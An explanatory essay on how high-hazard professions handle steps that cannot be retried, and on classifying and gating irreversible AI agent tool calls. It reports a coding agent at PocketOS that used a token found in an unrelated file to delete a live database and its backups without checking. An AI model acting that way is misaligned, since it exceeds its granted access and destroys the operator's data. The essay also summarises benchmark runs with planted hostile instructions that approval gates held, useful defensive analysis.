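# How surgery, aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight work without retries, and what follows for AI agents

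## Why some work cannot be learned by trial and error

In most kinds of work, people correct a mistake by doing the job again, as a programmer does when code crashes. Surgery, aviation, nuclear power and spaceflight include steps that cannot be repeated after a serious error. Over several decades, people in these fields have developed ways to get such steps right the first time, by practising beforehand, checking one another and committing in stages, and to limit the damage when something still goes wrong. Since the 1980s, social scientists and engineers have argued about how well these methods work and whether other fields can copy them. The debate now also matters for AI agents, which are software systems that act on computers and equipment on someone's behalf, because some of their actions cannot be undone.

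### What a retry is worth

A retry is another attempt at the same task after a failure, with the effects of the failure removed or harmless. If a task succeeds 95% of the time, someone allowed three independent tries fails only if all three fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 of the time, or once in 8,000. Three tries therefore raise the success rate to about 99.99%. In general, if each try succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent tries succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^n$.

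Without retries, small error rates compound over a long operation. If an operation has $k$ steps and each independently succeeds with probability $p$, the whole operation succeeds with probability $p^k$. With twenty steps at 99% each, it succeeds 82% of the time and fails in nearly one case in five. Raising the overall success rate to 95% would require 99.74% at every step. Allowing one independent retry of each 99% step would raise the success rate to 99.99% per step and 99.8% for the operation.

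Most real operations include some steps that can be retried and some that cannot. Suppose an operation has twenty steps and each attempt at a step succeeds 99% of the time. If eighteen steps allow one retry and two allow none, the operation succeeds 97.8% of the time, and the two steps without a retry cause more than nine-tenths of the failures.

These figures are best cases because they assume that every failure is noticed and that the tries are independent. If half of all failures go unnoticed, a second try raises a 95% success rate only to 97.4%, instead of 99.75%. Tries are not independent when the worker misunderstands a certain kind of case and gets it wrong every time. If one case in a hundred is of that kind, and a single try still succeeds 95% of the time overall, three tries succeed 99.0% of the time instead of 99.99%, which means about eighty times as many failures.

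Retries also let people find out how often a method fails and why. Where failure does serious harm, they have to get that knowledge some other way. A short clean record is a poor substitute, because ten flawless operations in a row are still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of one in four.

### What cannot be taken back

To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon closes and cuts the small duct that connects it to the main bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut. In inflamed tissue the two ducts can look alike, and the surgeon may cut the main one by mistake. Surgeons can build a replacement from a loop of bowel, but the patient does not get the original duct back.

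A pilot, by contrast, can pass the point of no return without damaging anything. Before each take-off, the crew calculates a decision speed. Above that speed, the plane can no longer stop on the remaining runway, so they must take off even if an engine has just failed.

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the crew shuts the reactor down. If cooling water no longer covers the fuel, the metal around it overheats and reacts with steam, and eventually the fuel melts. In March 1979, about half of one reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and that reactor never ran again. In spaceflight, an engine burn uses propellant that cannot be replaced. A probe arriving at a planet usually has a few minutes near its closest approach to brake into orbit, and if its engine does not fire then, it flies past. Radio signals take too long for controllers on Earth to step in.

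An AI agent is a system that uses a language model (a program trained on large quantities of text to produce text) to pursue a goal by taking actions through software tools. A person states the goal, and the software around the model gives it a list of tools. The model produces a tool call, which is a request in a set format to read a file, say, or to send a payment. The software carries out the call and returns the result, and the model produces the next call. This loop runs until the model reports that the work is complete or some limit stops it. Much of what agents do well depends on retries. A coding agent, for example, runs a test, gets an error message, changes the code and runs the test again. But the same loop can issue a call that erases a database with no backup, emails private records to a stranger or opens a valve in a plant. These actions are irreversible, meaning that the person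 or system that took them cannot fully restore what was there before. A call that wipes a disk has the same form as one that reads a file, and an agent may make hundreds of calls in one task, so a small chance of an irreversible mistake on each call can add up to a large one over the whole task.

### Learning without errors

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying how some organisations manage operations in which serious errors are unacceptable. Roberts, a member of the group, recounts its history in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. Her colleagues were Todd La Porte and Gene Rochlin, and the psychologist Karl Weick soon joined them. Other researchers had studied disasters, but the Berkeley group chose organisations that seemed likely to fail and had not: the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system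 and the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant in California. Organisations that run hazardous operations for years with almost no serious failures became known as high-reliability organisations.

Rochlin later listed criteria that distinguish such organisations, and several concern the pressure they work under. The organisation must stay safe to keep its permission to operate. It must also keep its service running, because the public complains almost at once when air traffic slows or the power goes off, and the organisation cannot easily give up a little safety to gain a little capacity. It is therefore reluctant to learn its primary task by trial and error, for fear that "the first error will be the last trial", an idea that Roberts traces to a 1991 article by La Porte and Paula Consolini. Outside that task, it can still use trial and error where a mistake would do little harm.

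In 1987 Weick proposed imagination, other people's experience, stories and simulation as substitutes for trial and error. According to *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a summary of his article on PSNet, a US government patient-safety site, he thought that stories help people understand their system, the errors it is prone to and ways of handling them. A controller who hears how a colleague nearly put two aircraft on the same course can learn from it without facing the same danger. Weick also argued that people must become as complex as the systems they run, and he urged organisations to improve communication and to delegate. Each of his substitutes has limits. For example, people cannot imagine every failure, and a simulator reproduces only the behaviour that its builders knew about.

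The Berkeley researchers mostly watched, because they thought interviews and questionnaires were of little use when nobody yet knew what to ask. They found that routine decisions followed the hierarchy, but in emergencies whoever knew most made the decisions, regardless of rank. Crews trained continually and duplicated both people and equipment. A second crew member watched the first, and the aircraft carriers used twenty kinds of communication device, from radios to telephones powered by the speaker's voice.

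Roberts acknowledges that the group saw these organisations late in their lives, after they had taken many years to reach the performance the researchers admired. Congress passed the first US law on certifying aircraft and licensing pilots in 1926, and in the 1930s air traffic staff tracked flights with maps, blackboards and boat-shaped weights, with no direct radio link to the aircraft. Aviation learned by trial and error over decades in which aircraft crashed, and that experience is part of the reason today's controllers can avoid learning the same way.

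### The cost of forbidding error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought that the wish to avoid every error was itself dangerous. He made this argument in *Trial Without Error* (Wildavsky, 1979), a letter dated four days after the accident at Three Mile Island began, which defended his earlier article "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All". He argued that if people may act only when they know the outcome, they can do nothing new. First models are rarely reliable, and they improve because users find the faults and engineers remove them. With fewer trials, people have fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults remain. In his view, a society becomes safer by making errors and correcting them, and a rule against errors prevents this.

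Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which is preventing harm before it occurs, from resilience, the capacity to overcome it afterwards. Anticipation requires either experience or theory. Where experience is too dangerous to gather, people have only theory, which can generate an endless list of possible harms. Guarding against all of them costs so much that only large organisations can pay, and they tend to respond to everything in the same way. Unwelcome events then become rarer, but an unexpected one is more likely to become a catastrophe because defences are uniform and few resources are spare. He recommended guarding against the most likely and worst dangers, keeping many different sources of energy in use and relying on recovery for the rest.

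Wildavsky compared the refusal of risk to a parody of a 1930s gangster film, in which a man's first mistake is his last. Twelve years later La Porte and Consolini offered nearly the same rule as a serious description of air traffic control and aircraft carriers. The two positions are closer than this suggests, because Wildavsky wrote that the choice between anticipation and resilience is a matter of balance. His 1988 book, *Searching for Safety*, accepts that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm, though it holds that learning from error is usually better. That argument works where an error is small enough to survive and clear enough to learn from. It is much weaker where an error destroys whatever was supposed to recover, or does harm that later improvement can't undo. What a surgeon learns from severing a patient's bile duct may help the next patient, but it doesn't help the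 injured one.

That last point is the useful part of the objection for anyone who must do irreversible work. Banning errors in the operation itself makes sense only if people can make plenty of them elsewhere, such as in practice and small trials. An organisation that forbids mistakes there too may keep a clean record, but it will learn very little.

### Whether good organisation is enough

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that any amount of organisational care could make certain technologies safe. His normal accident theory, developed after Three Mile Island and published in *Normal Accidents* (1984), concerns systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that designers and operators did not foresee. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads quickly from one part to the next, leaving little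 time or slack for anyone to step in. Perrow argued that when a system has both properties, small failures will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody understands in time to stop. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

Three Mile Island was his model case. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, while a light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed. Another instrument led the operators to believe the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Each step made sense given what they believed, but together they uncovered the reactor core.

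Perrow also argued that adding backups, the usual remedy, makes things worse, because backups make a system more complex and encourage people to take risks. The space shuttle *Challenger* had two rubber seals, called O-rings, in each joint of its booster rockets. According to *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009), the failure of the first seal led to the failure of the second, and confidence in the second had helped to persuade managers to launch in cold weather. In *The Limits of Safety*, the political scientist Scott Sagan extended the argument with a collection of near misses in the handling of US nuclear weapons, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Such examples cannot easily settle this dispute because, as Leveson and colleagues observe, a reader can take the same record as proof of good luck or of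 good defences.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her co-authors think that both camps have misdescribed the systems they write about. They object to Perrow partly because his ratings don't match the accident record. He put nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex and tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon had gone off by accident in more than sixty years, and airliners have a very low accident rate. He put manufacturing at the safe end, but oil refineries and chemical plants have many accidents. The mismatch arises partly because he left out the size of the hazard. A teddy bear factory would not endanger the town around it, however complex it was. He also gave whole industries a single rating, although two reactors can differ greatly in design. Perrow conceded in a footnote that he might have inferred the complexity of some systems from a rough idea of how often they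 have accidents, which would make the theory circular.

For anyone hoping to apply the Berkeley group's findings, the more important criticism from Leveson and colleagues is that the organisations it praised had slack. In air traffic control, engineers had divided the airspace into sectors with narrow, controlled handovers between them, and had put enough distance between aircraft that controllers could correct a mistake before it became dangerous. The researchers watched aircraft carriers in peacetime, when a captain can delay or divert flights in bad weather with few consequences. Both operations used technology that changed slowly and that its users understood almost completely. Leveson and colleagues count only a few major changes in about 75 years of carriers, the largest of which was the arrival of jets. Safety was also close to being the whole purpose of the work, whereas in most organisations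 it competes with other aims. Before the loss of the shuttle *Columbia*, for example, NASA gave its shuttle staff a screensaver that counted down the seconds to the deadline for completing the space station.

On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor may call off a landing, a practice La Porte and Consolini admired. Leveson and colleagues argue that this works because the sailor can move the system in only one direction, to a state that is almost always safe, with little other traffic nearby. At a busy airport, the same freedom can create a new danger. Pilots who abandoned a landing and climbed away have come too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. An individual pilot cannot see enough of the system to avoid this, so the people who design the procedures and runways have to prevent it.

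Leveson and colleagues' deepest objection is that reliability and safety are different things. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires, but a system made of reliable components can still destroy itself. The Mars Polar Lander crashed in 1999 although every part worked. When its landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced a brief false signal, which was normal. The software treated that signal as touchdown, as it was designed to, and shut off the engines above the surface. A second set of legs and a second computer running the same software would not have prevented the crash. Leveson and colleagues therefore rank backups among the least effective ways to make a system safe, behind removing the hazard, simplifying the design and making parts less dependent on each other.

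The Berkeley group has answers to some of this. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes carrier flight operations as the most extreme and least stable work the group studied. The crew is young and largely inexperienced, half of the officers leave each year, and the ship has to rebuild its working organisation from scratch about every eighteen months. A stable crew therefore cannot explain the carriers' record. But Leveson's point was about stable technology, and the carriers fit that description well.

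Another possible reply is that the slack in air traffic control, her best example, came from people's choices. They chose to separate the aircraft and accept the lost capacity, and they kept to that choice for decades, which is the sort of discipline the Berkeley group was trying to explain. If that is right, part of the disagreement is about whether the cause of safety is the design or the people who insisted on it despite the lost capacity.

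The Berkeley researchers largely accept the criticism of how they chose their cases. Roberts acknowledges that most of this research picks organisations because they are reliable and then looks for what they have in common. Without a comparison group of organisations that did the same things and failed, nobody can say which practices matter. She illustrates the risk with a story she calls apocryphal, in which an officer asks why one member of a gun crew always stands to the side with his arm out and his fist closed. Nobody knows until a veteran explains that the man is holding the horses. Some of the practices the researchers recorded on carriers may be just as irrelevant to reliability. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) again judged the group's conclusions to be of limited use for complex, high-risk systems. *High reliability organizations*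 (2019), a blog post that takes up Sagan's comparison, still treats it as an open question whether the ideal is "more chimera than reality".

### What the theories predict for a new technology

The theories disagree mostly about explanations when a technology is old and familiar, but they disagree more sharply when it is new, changes quickly and is not well understood by anyone.

Perrow's reasoning leads to the bleakest forecast. If the new system is complex and tightly coupled, serious accidents will happen whatever its operators do, and added safeguards will create more interactions. The sensible responses would then be to redesign the system or do without it, and Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear weapons and nuclear power. A run without accidents would have to be long to count much against his view.

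The Berkeley researchers would expect an organisation to do better, even with an unfamiliar technology, if it trains constantly, worries about small failures and listens to its experts. Their own history suggests that the improvement takes many years. La Porte and Consolini also described the organisations they studied as having nearly full technical knowledge of their work, which people lack when a technology is new. Wildavsky would expect the first versions to fail, and would want many small and varied trials early on, while failures still do little damage. Leveson and her colleagues think risk depends on the particular design, how much uncertainty remains and how fast people change things, so the kind of technology does not determine success or failure. On their view, a design that leaves out the hazard will help more than good habits borrowed from air traffic control.

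These fields' habits are hard to apply to AI agents. Developers train a language model instead of specifying its parts, so nobody has the near-complete technical knowledge that the Berkeley group found in the organizations it studied. Developers also replace their models far faster than the Navy replaced its landing gear. Backups can fail for the same reason as the originals, as they did on *Challenger*, because a second copy of the same model is likely to misread an instruction the same way the first did.

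In another respect, agents are easier to handle than anything the four professions deal with. Leveson and colleagues separate the natural properties of a process, which engineers must accept, from the system that engineers build around it, which they can change. A surgeon cannot copy the patient to practise on, but a company that deploys an agent can copy the files, hold outgoing payments for a day or withhold the tool that deletes, and so decide how many of the agent's steps are irreversible. The company can then let the agent make many of Wildavsky's low-consequence errors, provided it arranges for them to happen where they do no harm.

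## Finding the steps that cannot be undone

People cannot give every step the same attention, and attention helps far more at some steps than at others. The twenty-step operation described earlier, with two steps that allow no retry, succeeds 97.8% of the time. If workers cut their error rate tenfold at the eighteen steps that allow a retry, the success rate rises only to 98.0%. The same improvement at the other two steps raises it to 99.6%. Each profession therefore tries to identify the steps that allow no retry before the work begins.

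### Critical steps and hazardous commands

The nuclear industry calls such a point a critical step. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Human Performance Improvement Handbook* (2009), which borrows heavily from commercial nuclear plants, defines it as any step, series of steps or action that "will cause irreversible harm" to equipment, people or the environment if performed improperly. Idaho National Laboratory, a Department research site, uses a looser definition, in which the step is "typically irreversible" and an error "could" lead to an unwanted outcome. Almost any step in a reactor building could lead to something unwanted, so the looser definition makes the list of critical steps much longer, and workers soon stop paying special attention to a label they see on every page. But "will," read strictly, excludes a step where an error does harm only one time in five.

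*The Hidden Power of Critical Steps* (2025), an article for members of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, applies the idea of critical steps to refineries and chemical plants. It is based on the premise that people will make errors whatever their training. A company can prevent an error, make it less likely or limit its consequences. After an error at a critical step, the company can often do little to limit the consequences, so most of the effort has to come before the step.

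These three definitions leave out preparation. *Critical Steps* (2021), by Tony Muschara, Ron Farris and Jim Marinus, includes it by also counting a step as critical if a mistake in an earlier action makes it harmful. When an electrician cuts a cable, the cut is the critical step, because if the cable is live the harm is immediate and irreversible. But the electrician may cut perfectly and still die because a colleague switched off the wrong circuit an hour earlier. Finding critical steps therefore takes two passes through the procedure, one to find the actions that can do immediate and lasting harm, and another to find the earlier actions that make those safe or deadly. The Department of Energy's handbook calls the result of bad preparation a latent condition, which does no apparent harm until something triggers it.

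NASA's engineers begin with a harm, such as the death of a crew member, and look for everything that could lead to it. Under NASA's software safety standard, a command is hazardous if executing it could cause such a harm, including when someone sends it by accident or out of order. A command that only weakens a protection also counts, for instance one that removes a barrier that keeps an engine from firing. Sending such a command has no visible effect, but it can make the next mistake fatal.

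Once engineers have identified a hazard, its severity determines how many failures the design must survive. For cargo on the space shuttle, NASA required that no two failures or operator errors, in any combination, could cause a catastrophe. If the danger was an event happening at the wrong moment, such as a satellite's rocket motor firing in the cargo bay, the design needed three independent barriers, called inhibits. For lesser hazards, the design had to survive one failure. Later rules for crewed spacecraft required designs to survive at least one failure without catastrophe, and an analysis of each design determined whether it had to survive more. NASA's software rules similarly require that no single event or action can set off an identified hazard. The software must also check that the conditions for a safety-critical command are met before carrying it out.

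Three inhibits make it very unlikely that a motor fires by accident, but they also make it less likely to fire when the crew needs it. If the crew can remove each inhibit 99% of the time, they can remove all three only 97% of the time. NASA's engineers account for this by separating functions that must work from functions that must not. For a probe that has minutes to brake into orbit, failing to act is as final as acting wrongly, and adding inhibits makes that failure more likely.

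### What a surgeon must see before cutting

In gallbladder removal, surgeons have turned the critical step into a short list of things to see. The surgeon usually works through small incisions, with a camera and long instruments, and the critical step is to clip and cut the cystic duct (the small duct from the gallbladder) and the artery that supplies it. In 1995 Steven Strasberg and his colleagues described the view that the surgeon should have before doing so and called it the critical view of safety. It has three criteria:

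- The surgeon has cleared the fat and fibrous tissue from the triangle formed by the cystic duct, the main duct coming from the liver, and the liver's lower edge.
- The surgeon has separated the lowest third of the gallbladder from the liver, so that the surface of the liver behind it is visible.
- Two structures, and only two, run into the gallbladder.

The criteria are meant to reveal when a surgeon has mistaken the main duct for the cystic duct. The cystic duct ends at the gallbladder, whereas the main duct runs past it and up into the liver. Once the triangle is clear and the lower gallbladder is free, a surgeon who has made this mistake should see the duct continue past the gallbladder, or find a structure that shouldn't be there. The surgeon doesn't have to expose the main duct, which would put it at risk. A surgeon who can't get this view must not cut and has to choose another course.

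None of the three criteria concerns skill with the instruments, and a study of 252 injuries suggests that this is right. For *Causes and Prevention of Laparoscopic Bile Duct Injuries* (2003), Lawrence Way and colleagues analysed operative records, X-ray images and 22 videotapes, using what psychologists know about perception and error. They judged that a visual illusion was the main cause in 97% of cases and found faulty technique in only 3%. In the most common type of injury, 61% of the total, the surgeon deliberately cut the main duct, believing it was the cystic duct. Surgeons noticed the injury during the operation in only a quarter of cases, and many described the operation as routine in their reports.

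The Department of Energy's handbook distinguishes a slip, in which a person does something other than what they intended, from a mistake, in which the intention is wrong for the situation. Nearly all of Way's surgeons made mistakes. Steadier hands would not have helped them, and a warning to be careful might not have either, since they saw no reason for doubt. A criterion that requires surgeons to look for evidence against their belief is more likely to prevent such mistakes.

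Way and his colleagues studied only operations that went wrong, so their figures do not show how often surgeons have the same illusion and catch it in time. They also knew the outcome when they assigned the causes, and most cases had no video. It is also hard to measure how many injuries the critical view prevents. If surgeons injure the duct in 4 operations out of 1,000, a trial would need about 11,700 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a precaution halves the rate. The case for the critical view therefore rests mostly on anatomy and observational comparisons.

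### Sorting an agent's tool calls

Surgeons and reactor crews mostly follow written procedures, so someone can mark the critical steps in advance. An AI agent produces its steps as it goes, so nobody can mark them beforehand, but people can classify the kinds of calls available to it.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) proposes five classes for finding steps that cannot be undone and applies them to 536 real tools from 20 collections. The tools all follow the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting models to software.

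| Class | What recovery takes | A tool in this class | Tools | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, as nothing outside changes | Read rows from a database | 333 | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Save a version of some code | 31 | Act, then notify |
| R2, compensable | A known further action, at a bounded cost, that leads to an acceptable state | Create a database table | 18 | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
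| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Close a browser tab | 39 | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | No recovery or compensation | Run a query that changes a database | 115 | Never act without explicit authorisation |

The label "irreversible" is narrower here than the earlier definition, which also covers R2 and R3 actions. Those actions have separate labels because a refund, or a call to someone with the right access, may still offset much of the damage.

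A call counts as R1 only if it meets three conditions. First, someone must have recorded the earlier state in full before the call. Second, the principal, meaning the person or system on whose authority the agent acts, must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. Third, no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log may meet only the first condition, because it shows the old value but gives nobody the power to restore it. A deleted public message fails the third condition, however good the backup is, because people may already have read it.

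The same tool can belong in different classes depending on the call. A general database tool can count customers or delete them. Waghmare and Sufi therefore give each tool the class of its broadest effect and let written rules lower it for narrow, recognisable forms. They warn against rules that look only for danger words, because a query that begins with the usual word for reading can still run a function that changes something. If the classifier does not recognise a call, it assigns R4. These defaults are sensible and resemble a surgeon's duty not to cut a duct until its identity is clear.

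The classes do not measure harm. A thank-you note sent to the right customer is R4 because nobody can unsend it, but almost no one would call it a critical step. Reopening a valve an hour after shutting it restores its position exactly, but the plant may have overheated in between. The classes also cover only calls that work as requested, not tools that malfunction. To find an agent's critical steps, somebody still has to combine the class with a judgement of what is at stake, as NASA does when it sets failure tolerance by severity.

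### How far to trust the labels

Toolmakers can already label their tools for safety with the Model Context Protocol's optional hints, which indicate whether a tool only reads, whether it can destroy something, and whether it reaches the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi translated these hints into their classes and compared them with the registry for the 481 tools where they could find hints. The classes differed for 118 tools (24.5%), with the hint-based class higher for 85 and lower for 33. If an operator required approval for everything from R2 up, relying on the hints would let 20 tools run without approval that need it according to the registry. Ten of these have a read-only hint but are in R4 in the registry. Another 41 tools would stop for approval unnecessarily, if the registry is right. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable because no combination of hints translates into R2.

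The 24.5% figure is not a reliable measure of how often toolmakers mislabel their tools, because Waghmare and Sufi drafted the registry with AI assistance and describe its labels as drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, matching the draft on 75 and choosing a higher class for 67. He was a co-author, and for 139 of the ratings he approved an AI system's suggestions in batches. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, which are the hard cases, so the match rate of about half does not represent the whole registry. I think the most informative result, though it rests on a single reviewer, is that the draft called 31 of the sampled tools restorable, while Sufi gave only 2 tools in the whole sample an R1 rating.

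The reviewer disagreed with the draft mostly over assumptions about whether an outsider might have noticed the change and who could reverse it. These questions depend on where an agent is running, so a registry that covers everyone's tools can't resolve them. Waghmare and Sufi later ran experiments in undoing file, code and database changes, and found exceptions to some of the registry's recovery claims.

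They also tested the classes by replaying 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. The runs came from two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. In 949 runs, the testers had planted hostile instructions in the material the agent read. For each call, the replay showed whether a given rule would have held it at an approval gate, where an action waits until a person or a rule allows it. One of these rules, the session guard, puts any call that can send data out into class R4 once the agent has read data, unless the destination is on an approved list.

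| Rule | Calls held in 1,209 ordinary runs | Attack actions held, of 29 | Successful ordinary runs with no hold, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold only high-severity calls | 1,087 | 9 | 312 |
| Hold writes, allow reads | 1,895 | 18 | 118 |
| Session guard | 1,904 | 29 | 119 |
| Session guard, with web pages as ordinary reads | 1,891 | 18 | 119 |

The guard held all 29 attack actions and caused only nine more interruptions than the plain rule about writes. But its advantage vanished when Waghmare and Sufi stopped treating a visit to a web page as a possible way for data to leak. The 29 were also selected from 47 successful attacks because the researchers could tie these to a particular action. No agent ran with the guard switched on, so nobody knows what the agents would have done after a refusal, or whether people would have approved the attacks anyway. The last column may matter most to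 anyone who has to work with such a system, since about 85% of the ordinary runs that had succeeded would have stopped at least once for approval under the guard.

### Searching for a way back

A label records someone's earlier judgement that an action can be undone. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for a way to undo a call before allowing it. A domain expert first writes down, for each tool that changes something, which other tool reverses it, under what conditions and at what loss. When the agent proposes a call, POLAR checks these entries against the current records and tries to assemble a sequence of actions that would undo the call.

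Each undo step $u$ gets a score $\phi(u)$ between 0 and 1. An exact inverse scores $w$, the author's confidence in the entry. A conditional inverse scores $w$ if its condition holds and 0 if it does not. A compensating action scores $w(1-w_{\text{loss}})$, where $w_{\text{loss}}$ stands for what it fails to recover, such as a cancellation fee. An action that uses something up for good, or has effects outside the system, scores 0. The whole sequence $\pi$ gets the score of its weakest step:

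$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u)$$

POLAR blocks the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is under 0.80. With a confidence of 0.9, a cancellation that loses 10% scores 0.81 and goes through, while one that loses 15% scores 0.765 and is blocked.

Taking the minimum means that one low-scoring step gives the whole sequence a low score. It also doesn't account for the sequence's length, so ten steps at 0.81 score the same as one. If the scores were chances of a successful undo, ten such steps would all succeed only 12% of the time. But the scores are people's confidence in their own entries, and POLAR never runs the undo to check them. Kang and colleagues therefore describe the sequence as a hypothesis about recovery.

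The tests of POLAR used six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company, with 150 attempts for each combination of model and business. Each attempt received a task reward from 0 to 1 for how well the agent completed the job. POLAR raised the average reward in 8 of the 18 combinations. Four relatively weak models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on airline tasks. The strongest model, Qwen3.5-27B, did worse with POLAR in all three businesses, and the next strongest, gpt-oss-120B, lost 0.24 in the shop.

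Even the gains probably did not come from the search for an undo. The airline's entries contain no exact inverses, so when Kang and colleagues restricted POLAR to exact inverses, it blocked nearly every change to a booking. This crude version improved the weak model's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. A weak agent that makes many wrong changes may do better simply because it is stopped from making changes.

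The losses in the shop illustrate that tasks often require irreversible actions. POLAR mostly blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations there, because these have effects outside the shop's records, but customers may well have asked for them. Similarly, a surgeon has to cut the cystic duct to remove a gallbladder, despite the risk of cutting the wrong duct. The critical view lets the surgeon cut once there is enough evidence that it is the right duct, whereas POLAR checks only whether an action can be undone, not whether it is the right one.

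### When the user changes course

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) presents a similar classification for a different problem, in which a user changes the instructions while the agent is working. It sorts actions into four classes. Idempotent actions, such as reading a file, leave the world unchanged. Reversible actions, such as creating a file that can be deleted, have an exact inverse. Compensable actions have no inverse, but a later action can make the result acceptable, as when an airline cancels a ticket for a fee. Irreversible actions, such as settling a payment, have no compensation or only one that costs too much.

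Their formula for the idempotent class is looser than their description of it. The formula requires only that doing the action twice has the same effect as doing it once. Deleting a file passes that test, because a second deletion has no further effect. Anyone building on the scheme should use the description, which requires that the action change nothing.

The paper derives an "irreversibility cost principle" from these classes. If new instructions conflict with what the agent has already done, a reversible action takes one undo to fix, a compensable action leaves a loss that no algorithm can avoid, and an irreversible action makes it impossible to satisfy the new instructions in full. Each result follows from the definition of its class, so the proof is short and can't establish whether a given action has the right label. It does show that a better model won't help after the fact, and that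 the remedy lies in the tools, for example building in cancellation or arranging the work so that irreversible steps come late.

The classifications treat email differently. Zhai and colleagues call a sent email compensable, since the agent can send a correction. Under the rules of Waghmare and Sufi, the intended delivery of content to an outsider is R4 even if the sender can delete the stored copy. Either can be right, depending on the email's contents. A correction deals well enough with a wrong meeting time, but it does nothing about a list of patients' names. For an operator who has to choose one rule in advance, R4 is safer, but it causes many more interruptions.

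### How often agents act irreversibly

Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio, the share of an agent's available tools that are idempotent or reversible, and infer from it how many actions in a task of a given length will be hard or impossible to reverse. This assumes that agents use all their tools about equally. If they did so with the 536 tools in the registry, of which 364 are R0 or R1, about a third of their calls would be hard or impossible to reverse.

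Irreversible actions appear to be much rarer in actual use. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's study of how customers use its models, found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic's definition does not match either of the classifications above, but no plausible difference in wording would explain the gap between a third and less than a hundredth. Agents mostly read, search and edit, using the same harmless tools repeatedly.

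The 0.8% is a model's estimate. Anthropic had its language model, Claude, classify individual calls from the company's public interface, using the preceding instructions and conversation as context. The surrounding analysis used a random sample of 998,481 calls. If the 0.8% comes from the same sample, it amounts to about 8,000 calls. For privacy reasons, Anthropic's researchers could not read the underlying data, and they validated the classifications on internal data where they could.

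The method could have made the figure too high or too low. The researchers could not tell real actions from simulated ones, such as trades that nobody executed or staged data thefts in security tests. They sampled calls instead of tasks, so long coding jobs with hundreds of small edits count heavily, and software engineering makes up nearly half of the total. Claude could not see the customer's systems, so it could not check whether a deleted file had a backup. All the traffic came from one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026.

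Even if the 0.8% figure is accurate, irreversible calls can affect a much larger share of tasks. If they fell at random, a task of 100 calls would have a 55% chance of including at least one. They probably cluster instead, with many in customer service and few in code editing, so some agents make them constantly and others hardly ever. Operators need the figure for their own agent, which they can get by counting its calls.

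Anthropic also found that 80% of calls came from agents that seemed to have some safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval, and that 73% seemed to have a person involved. Both figures are more likely to be too high than too low, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Human involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on complex ones. Anthropic did not report the most relevant figure here, which is how many of the irreversible calls had a person watching.

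### Nine seconds at PocketOS

One such call caused a loss in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder, Jer Crane, published an account of the incident. A coding agent was doing routine work in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

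When the agent ran into a credential that did not match, it could have stopped and reported the problem. Instead it set out to fix it by deleting a storage volume, the virtual disk that holds a system's data, at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's systems. To do that it needed a token, a piece of text that works like a password for software, and it found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway's tokens of that kind allowed much more, including deletion.

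The agent then sent the delete request. Railway's interface carried it out without asking for confirmation, and the volume turned out to hold the live customer data. Railway kept the volume's backups on the same volume, so they were deleted too. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. Rental businesses that used PocketOS lost access to their recent bookings while customers were arriving to collect cars.

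When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. A model's account of its own earlier output is weak evidence of why it produced that output, but this one fits the sequence of calls. In the handbook's terms, the deletion was a mistake and not a slip. The request was well formed and did what such a request does, like the clean cut through the wrong duct, but the agent had not looked for evidence that the volume belonged to something else.

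Much of the harm came from two latent conditions, either of which could have remained in place for years. People had left a powerful token where an agent could read it, and had designed a system in which deleting the data also deleted the backups. A rule that held every R4 call would probably have caught the deletion, but only if it also covered requests the agent sent directly to Railway, outside its usual list of tools.

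Reports differ on how much data PocketOS recovered. According to early reports, which relied on Crane's account, the company fell back on a copy about three months old and rebuilt bookings from payment records and emails. Later reports described Railway recovering data from its own systems, but disagreed on how complete the recovery was. In Waghmare and Sufi's classification, the deletion was R4 if the data was gone for good and R3 if Railway's staff could restore it. PocketOS could not restore the data alone in either case, and nobody there knew whether the deletion was R3 or R4 when the request went out.

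## Practising in simulators before the real thing

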